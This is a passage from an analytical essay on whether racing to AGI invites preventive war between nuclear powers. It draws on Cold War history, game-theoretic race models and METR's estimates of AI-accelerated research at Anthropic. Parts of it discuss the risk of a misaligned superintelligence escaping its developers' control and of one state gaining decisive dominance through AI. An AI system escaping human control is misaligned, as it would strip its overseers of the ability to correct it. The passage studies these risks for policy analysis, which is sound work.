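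The first three variables correspond roughly to p1, p2 and the costs in the worked example. The fourth matters because a government avoids the costs of war only if peace lasts. A government that is sure it will eventually have to fight has much less reason to wait.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most of the public debate, including the proposals by Yudkowsky and Stokes, is about stopping AGI before anybody has it.

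The worked example suggests why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a state trying to prevent the first AGI. The state with the monopoly knows that the technology works and has a better idea of what a second AGI would do to its position. If AGI has also improved its weapons and defences, it has a better chance of winning and expects to suffer less. The other state has to act on a forecast, against a rival whose forces are intact. If that is right, a government that races to AGI because it fears attack may later be tempted to attack.

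A monopoly might help less than this suggests. Thirty years after his article on war, Fearon argued in a chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He writes that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches into auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker. If he is right, a nuclear state that fell behind in AI would lose much less than it feared, and a state with a monopoly would still have good reason to fear retaliation.

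Other writers who use the same theory are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's article to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops it. Patell and Guest note that published views on the likelihood of preventive conflict differ dramatically. They put Burdette and Demelash at the low end and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, at the high end.

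Much of this disagreement is about how fast and how decisive the change will be. Clark (2025), discussing the RAND study in *Import AI 430*, explains that if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can expect to catch up. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly, that state may think it has to act now or never. The phrase "low in absolute terms" is also imprecise. It would cover a 2% chance of war between the United States and China, which most people would still find alarming.

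### Why belief matters more than truth

The probabilities in the worked example are leaders' own estimates. A president who wrongly believes that a rival's AGI will make nuclear deterrence useless has the same reason to attack as one who is right. According to the RAND study, as Clark quotes it, an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage from being first.

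Karl Mueller makes the same point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks leaders' expectations matter more for deterrence than how quickly anyone is actually approaching AGI. He compares Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race with Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because the alternative looked even worse to them.

Governments may also misjudge who controls the technology. DeepMind, a company owned by Google's parent, built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Yet Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. American leaders do little to discourage this view. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It may be only a slogan, but Chinese intelligence officers could reasonably treat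 it as evidence of American intentions.

Policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence may be helping to keep the peace at the moment. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, since they have no experience of it and little concrete evidence. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But if a rival's leading AIs were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

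This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Leaders won't prepare for an AI that escapes control unless they take AGI seriously, but taking it seriously gives them more reason to attack. Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders come to believe in AGI. Katzke (2025) uses this link between belief and conflict to argue against racing. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as those who want to race assume, then a state that races for it gives its nuclear-armed rivals a reason to intervene.

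### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1950

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was in much the same position as state A. It alone had the atomic bomb, and it knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. In January 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in a memorandum that if a country that was not a firm and trusted ally started to make atomic weapons, a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The historian Marc Trachtenberg (1988) found in *A "Wasting Asset"* that such thinking was surprisingly common in the early nuclear age, especially in the Air Force.

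The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, took the argument for preventive war furthest. Clay Blair wrote in a 1957 obituary for Life magazine that von Neumann used to say war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but of when". Blair also quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Both quotations are second-hand. Von Neumann's reasoning is sound if war is inevitable, because waiting then only lets the enemy grow stronger, but the war he predicted never happened.

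Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, wanted to use the American monopoly on atomic weapons to force the Soviet Union into an international authority that would control them. In Fearon's terms, this was an attempt to solve the commitment problem by creating a body that could enforce promises. In 1948 Russell wrote to Walter Marseille that Western Europe might be overrun in a war and lost to civilisation for centuries, and added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while."

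Russell later denied having called for war, and scholars still disagree about how close he came to doing so. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), Ray Perkins argued in his defence that he had proposed a conditional threat. Russell told the BBC in 1959 that he had hoped the Russians would give way, but that nobody can make a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs and he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. His view had changed once the Soviet Union could retaliate, which made a war more destructive.

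Even while the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it could not count on a quick or easy victory over the Soviet Union. It had only about 50 of the bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

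The American government also didn't know how much time it had before the Soviet Union got the bomb. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so an American attack planned for just before the CIA's date would have come almost four years too late.

The National Security Council formally considered preventive war in NSC-68, its secret strategy review of April 1950. The review expected the Soviet Union to have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States. It still rejected preventive war, partly because an atomic attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, and partly because the idea was "generally unacceptable to Americans".

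The arguments continued in public that summer, after the Korean War had begun. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

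Fearon's theory explains much of why the United States did not wage a preventive war against the Soviet Union under Truman. The chance of a clear victory was too low and the likely harm, especially to Western Europe, was too great. But the theory does not account for Truman's belief that such a war would be wrong, which also seems to have mattered.

The Soviet bomb brought some of the dangers people had feared, but it did not allow the Soviet Union to dominate the United States. The bomb may have encouraged Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and the arms race that followed came close to disaster more than once.

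### China, 1963 to 1964

China's nuclear programme appears to have been an easier target, because China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and had fallen out with the Soviet Union, its only powerful ally. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show how seriously American officials considered an attack.

President Kennedy was deeply worried about China's nuclear programme. In July 1963, he instructed Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already examined options ranging from diplomatic pressure to military attack.

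After Kennedy's death, officials became more doubtful. Robert Johnson, of the State Department's Policy Planning Council, argued in April 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He expected China to be cautious, because the United States would remain vastly stronger, and he thought even a successful attack would probably delay the programme by only a few years. If he was right, p2 in the worked example would have been barely lower than p1.

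On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of acting with the Soviet Union, or attacking China's nuclear sites if war began for some other reason. Moscow again showed no interest, and China carried out its test on 16 October. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the device used enriched uranium, which shows how incomplete their picture of the programme had been.

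Kennedy and Johnson faced nearly the same programme, but Kennedy was more inclined to attack it. In *All Options on the Table*, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2021) attributes the difference to what each man believed about the spread of nuclear weapons before he took office. Kennedy saw it as an acute danger, while Johnson was less alarmed. Johnson was also running for election as the less warlike candidate. The decision might have been closer if Kennedy had lived.

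We can't infer from these two episodes how often states decide against preventive war, because both are examples of restraint, and other governments have chosen differently, as Israel did when it attacked Osirak. They are also milder cases than the one people fear with AGI, because nuclear weapons made weaker states harder to conquer, whereas AGI might make the strongest state safe from retaliation.

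American leaders in the early 1960s saw the prospect of a Chinese nuclear bomb as a serious threat. In August 1963, President Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. In February 1972, more than seven years after China's first nuclear test, President Nixon flew to Beijing to improve relations.

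## What the first state to build AGI could gain

China's bomb took away some of the United States' freedom of action but not its independence. People who would risk war over AGI expect a state that comes second to lose far more, because they think whoever builds AGI first could rule everyone else permanently. Under the preventive-war model, a government has little reason to attack unless it expects a loss nearly that severe.

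The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014, defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Being the richest or best-armed state is not enough. In 1946 the United States had the world's largest economy and the only atomic bombs, but it could not get Soviet troops out of Poland.

### The argument in steps

The best-known case for expecting a decisive advantage is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024. It starts from an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up sharply because it no longer depends on the number of human experts. The leading state's head start would then grow into a huge difference in ability. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate a system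 at roughly human level from one far above it.

The leader would next use its AI to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, sensors that could find hidden nuclear forces, and robot factories that built thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thought the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. According to the paper, the winner could make its lead permanent by shutting down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. The doctrine assumes that the winner keeps control of its own AI. Aschenbrenner hoped instead that the United States, once it was clearly winning, would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of superintelligence.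 That offer would face the commitment problem.

The argument has become stronger since 2024, partly because it no longer depends on a leap in machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper from June 2026, considers what would happen if AI never got past human level but computing power kept growing. As 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) summarises it, 1,000 copies of a human-level AI, multiplying tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years. If the copies shared what they learned and thought a hundred times faster than people, they would together amount to a superintelligence. The paper also lists six possible obstacles.

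On this version, a state with far more chips than its rival could win even if their models were equally good. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can also point out that AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading company.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

That company is Anthropic. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

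METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration, with the rest due to other causes, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

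Anthropic's own earlier estimate was slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

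The difference matters because Anthropic has set itself warning thresholds for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), went further and concluded from her reading of the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

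Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, also considers recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

But AI has improved unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warns that it may not extend to other work. Research also requires judgement about what to try next. METR had models design new tests of AI for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's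 staff judged none of the designs useful.

The first step of Aschenbrenner's argument therefore has support, at least for work with checkable answers. But an intelligence explosion would require the pace of research to keep rising, not just to double once.

### Whether a lead of months would last

Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B and both improve by one unit a month, so A leads by six units. A then reaches the point where AI doubles its pace of improvement. Over the next six months A gains twelve units and B gains six, which doubles A's lead in capability to twelve units. B has now reached the same point and its pace doubles too, so it is still only six months behind.

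If the pace kept doubling, the gap in capability would keep growing, but B would still reach each level six months after A. Faster progress alone does not make A's lead permanent. For that, B would have to stall, perhaps for lack of chips, or A would have to use its six months to stop B. The dominance doctrine therefore depends on what the winner is able and willing to do to its rival in a short time.

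Theft or imitation could shorten that time further. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer a Chinese AGI, and Beijing could do the same to an American one. Anthropic evidently worries about imitation, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A country that stole the leading AGI model could quickly match its quality, but the gap in computing power would remain. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. If the DeepMind paper is right that enough copies of an AGI can together amount to superintelligence, theft would help China, which has fewer chips, less than it would help the United States.

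*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models whether an early lead in AGI would grow or fade. The leading bloc starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years. After that, imitation and the spread of technology narrow the gap between the two blocs, while several feedback loops widen it. In one loop, better AI speeds up further AI progress. In another, a richer bloc buys more hardware, uses more AI and learns from using it.

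Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the two blocs moved back towards equality. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma drew the assumptions evenly from very wide ranges, so these shares are not probabilities. Sytsma also assumed that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owner can rely on it.

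Nearly all the hundredfold gaps (96%) came from runs in which AI progress reinforced itself. Even then, the gap took about ten years on average to open. That is very fast for an economy but far slower than the decisive few months Aschenbrenner described, and it would give the follower time to strengthen its nuclear forces.

### Turning AGI into wealth and power

A state with a lasting lead in AI would still have to find specific, valuable tasks that AGI can do cost-effectively, a problem CNAS raises. For example, an AGI might design an excellent submarine, but that would add little to a navy whose only suitable shipyard could build one submarine a year.

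In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that military gains from AGI could come slowly. Even if AGI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories and fit the drones into an army. That takes thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and do not share all they know. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to the state that used AGI to reform its arms industry, and that success at such reform would depend more on the state's government and society than on the AI, so the country that invented AGI might not be the best at it.

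AGI could reduce a state's power as well as increase it through any of the five mechanisms that CNAS describes. New weapons and faster growth would help the first state to build it, but political upheaval at home could offset some of the gain.

### Whether AGI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

These gains would not let the winner permanently subjugate a nuclear-armed rival unless it could also escape retaliation. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. American superiority has neither made an invasion safe nor forced the Kim government to give up its nuclear weapons. A rival with a hundredth of the winner's income might be just as hard to conquer.

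Fearon sees two ways AGI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could enable a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons, or provide a nearly perfect defence against them. He considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives, and one could destroy several cities.

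The attacker might not know its odds of success. A strike of this kind depends on thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chances. AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics where, by contrast, a model can try repeatedly and a computer can check each attempt.

Fearon thinks hacking does not solve the problem. An attack on command systems would probably disable them only for a while, and states can protect them by keeping them off outside networks. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that AGI would have no reliable way to reach systems isolated in this way. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try.

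A perfect defence looks harder still. The rival could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or it could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon seems sceptical of the reply that AGI would detect every weapon that anyone tried to smuggle into the country.

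Much of Fearon's case rests on countermeasures, which take time to build. He accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike against a country that did not change its forces. China would have more reason to worry than the United States because its arsenal is much smaller. But the attacker would also need time to manufacture new sensors and interceptors, and decoys are usually simpler to make.

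Fearon also argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, including control people's minds, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Racing to build it would then make little sense, and the only rational course would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere. This conclusion is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Aschenbrenner's.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure that deterrence would survive. They expect that if it seemed about to fail, states would take dangerous precautions, such as letting more people order a launch or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically. These would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, whoever won the race.

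If deterrence held, Goldstein and Salib think the country that lost the race could still defend its own territory but would lose influence abroad. If the United States came second, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and China would probably win a conventional war there. Small countries that rely on American protection could be subjugated as a result, but the United States itself would have a smaller role in the world, which is a weak reason to risk having its cities destroyed.

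### What a case for war would have to show

Fear of coming second could justify a war only if the winner's advantage would be large enough to threaten the loser's independence, would last, and could be foreseen early enough for the loser to prevent it. The case is weakest on the last condition. Fearon may be wrong about the size of the advantage, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could build, and a ruthless winner might make even a short lead permanent. But even if Aschenbrenner is right about both the size and the duration of the advantage, a government could not know it in time.

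METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, and their estimates of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A foreign intelligence service would probably see much less. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration shows up only when one counts unreleased models. CNAS also warns that AGI may have no clear moment of arrival and that outsiders may be unable to observe it.

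Waiting for better evidence makes economic countermeasures less likely to work. Sytsma tested measures, such as tight controls on chips, that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Where AI progress reinforced itself, even the strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of cases. Starting earlier raised that to about 25%. Countermeasures would therefore be most effective while the gap was still small, before a government had strong evidence that it would grow.

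Leaders may act on what they believe the first state to build AGI would gain. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, participants who thought AGI would reward the first mover wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional processes.

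## Racing and the risk of a misaligned superintelligence

Building AGI first does not benefit a state that then loses control of it. The choice between racing and attacking a rival's programme therefore depends partly on how likely loss of control is and whether racing makes it more likely.

### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually believe that somebody will build AGI soon, whatever any one government does. If so, the world can only influence who builds it first, and would be better off with a careful builder that has decent values. Aschenbrenner added that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". Rendall and colleagues quote his suggestion that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment during the intelligence explosion. A state with a rival close behind couldn't do that without risking its lead. The United States could also use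 its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Sarah Kreps, in a collection with colleagues, argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

We can write the argument about care as a simple condition. Let m1 be the chance that our own state would lose control of its superintelligence, m2 the chance that the rival would lose control of its own, and r the probability that the rival builds one if we hold back. If we leave out the risk of war and assume that we would win the race, racing makes a loss of control less likely only if

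m1 < r × m2.

The argument for racing is much weaker if AGI is not inevitable. If the rival is certain to build a superintelligence, racing reduces the risk as long as we are more careful than the rival. But if the rival has only a 20% chance of building one, our chance of losing control has to be less than a fifth of what the rival's would be if it built one.

A lead also helps only if safety researchers can learn enough in the extra time it gives them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this with figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, AI companies working at full speed take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Strict regulation would reduce that chance to 40%.

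Gan sets the rate of safety research so that a 12-month pause would achieve the same reduction. At that rate, each month of research removes about 8% of the remaining danger. A six-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 57%. China lagged by roughly six months according to CAISI's July figures, so the United States could use up its whole lead and still face a more than even chance of catastrophe. A delay in which researchers learned nothing could do harm by exposing people to dangerous systems for longer.

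### How a race makes developers less careful

The idea that an AI race leads developers to neglect safety goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score wins.

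The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just under s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no incentive to overtake as long as s − Δ is no larger than s(1 − e), so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

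With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90%. If the lead stays at 0.3 but enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 40%. These percentages show why a close race between bitter rivals would be the most dangerous kind, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or capability on such a scale.

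More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Information can also raise the risk. The two-team figure falls to 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A spy's report that the rival is close behind could lead a government to drop precautions.

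The same formula gives a reason for slowing the rival down, because a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. But an attack would probably also increase enmity. If sabotage widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

Companies in the same country can also race each other. In Gan's main scenario, three competing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research effort at the level best for all three together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Removing the contest for first place would by itself close more than 90% of the gap between these two outcomes. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

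This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, since a government that wanted to use its lead to work on safety would have to restrain its own companies first. In September 2026, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed.

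Some experimental evidence also suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and a general willingness to take risks could all lead to unsafe choices. Each player's risk fell only on that player, which should, if anything, have made players more careful than states, whose mistakes would also harm others.

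### When both states accelerate

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reports that the first question many students ask once they understand the argument about extinction is why anyone is still building superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), offers one explanation. It describes two countries that each choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one without knowing what the other will do.

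The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger from a less safe AGI.

When the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. Accelerating therefore pays if

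(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When the rival accelerates, the country bears c whether or not it accelerates, so it loses nothing by accelerating too. If the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to do whatever the other does. They could settle on a careful pace or on an accelerated one.

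For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the left-hand side is 20. The table shows what one country can expect if c is below or above 20.

| Own pace and rival's pace | Own payoff if c = 10 | Own payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| Own accelerated, rival careful | 70 | 50 |
| Own careful, rival accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful. If c is 30, a country will be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, but will accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate.

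Verification matters because being careful is the better choice only if a country is sure enough that its rival is being careful too. With c at 30, it must be more than two-thirds sure, but with c at 100, it only needs to be more than 20% sure. Less reliable inspections can therefore be enough when the danger is greater. If c is only 10, even proof that the rival is being careful doesn't help, because accelerating is still the better choice.

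The RAND model and the older model by Armstrong and his co-authors deal with different kinds of information, though their conclusions seem to conflict. In the RAND model, it helps to know whether the rival is keeping to a careful pace, while in the older model, it does harm to know how close the rival is. In practice, inspectors would probably learn something about both.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. In the example with c at 10, the countries may still choose a careful pace if it earns enough in ordinary returns. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in a given round, each country has to earn only about 1.1 more per round when both are careful than it would by sprinting alone. If the chance is 50%, each has to earn 10 more. An agreement would therefore be easier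 to keep while AGI is far away.

The study assumes that one country's acceleration creates all the danger, so a second country joining the race adds none. This assumption, which the study lists among its limitations, makes racing look more attractive than it may be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model, in which a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause even if its rival keeps racing. Two states that are nearly level and less afraid of catastrophe will both race. In this model, states are more willing to pause if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

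Root's model is more pessimistic. Even in its simplest version, the United States and China sabotage each other, although they would get the most economic growth by cooperating. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the situation less stable. Cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI could make cooperation possible, much as a high c does in the RAND study. Leaders who don't believe in such risks would have little reason to cooperate in either model.

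But believing in the risks may not be enough to stop a race. Investors normally delay a project when its outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's *The Suicide Region* explains this by modelling the race as a contest to act first.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Racers assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing a mistake.

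If both are true, a state that races gives its rivals a strong reason to attack. Rivals who didn't understand what was happening might not attack, but they wouldn't be racing either, so there would be no need to beat them. The state could try to keep the project secret, but its data centres would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Tight security would give rivals more reason to destroy the technology, because they couldn't steal it.

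The assumption that AI would give one state a decisive advantage also implies that the AI would be harder to control. Only a very sudden jump in ability would give one state such an advantage, because other states would have time to catch up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump would leave researchers very little time to work out how to control the new system. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be far worse than losing control of a weaker one.

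Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence might not like the result, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. This is a problem for Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

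Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which works like the coordination game in the RAND study. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But the result depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that a lone winner would gain little. If racing alone were worth 12, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

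Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours racing. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. They would then race, because by their estimates racing halves the chance of the worst outcome.

Whether this is reasonable depends on how much worse extinction is than Chinese dominance. If losing control means extinction, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, then there is a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance if the United States holds back. Racing replaces these with a 10% chance of extinction, which is better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. But if China had a 50% chance of losing control, the risk of extinction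 would be 10% either way, and racing would remove the risk of Chinese dominance.

People have disagreed before about whether to risk human extinction to avoid defeat by a rival. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might make the opposite choice, accepting a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than falling behind.

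Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. A race would encourage armed forces to automate decisions, perhaps including those about nuclear weapons, and leave less time to think in a crisis. It could also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

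A race could also increase the risk of losing control of a superintelligence. It would take time and money away from safety research, make governments more secretive, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. The least careful developer might finish first. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

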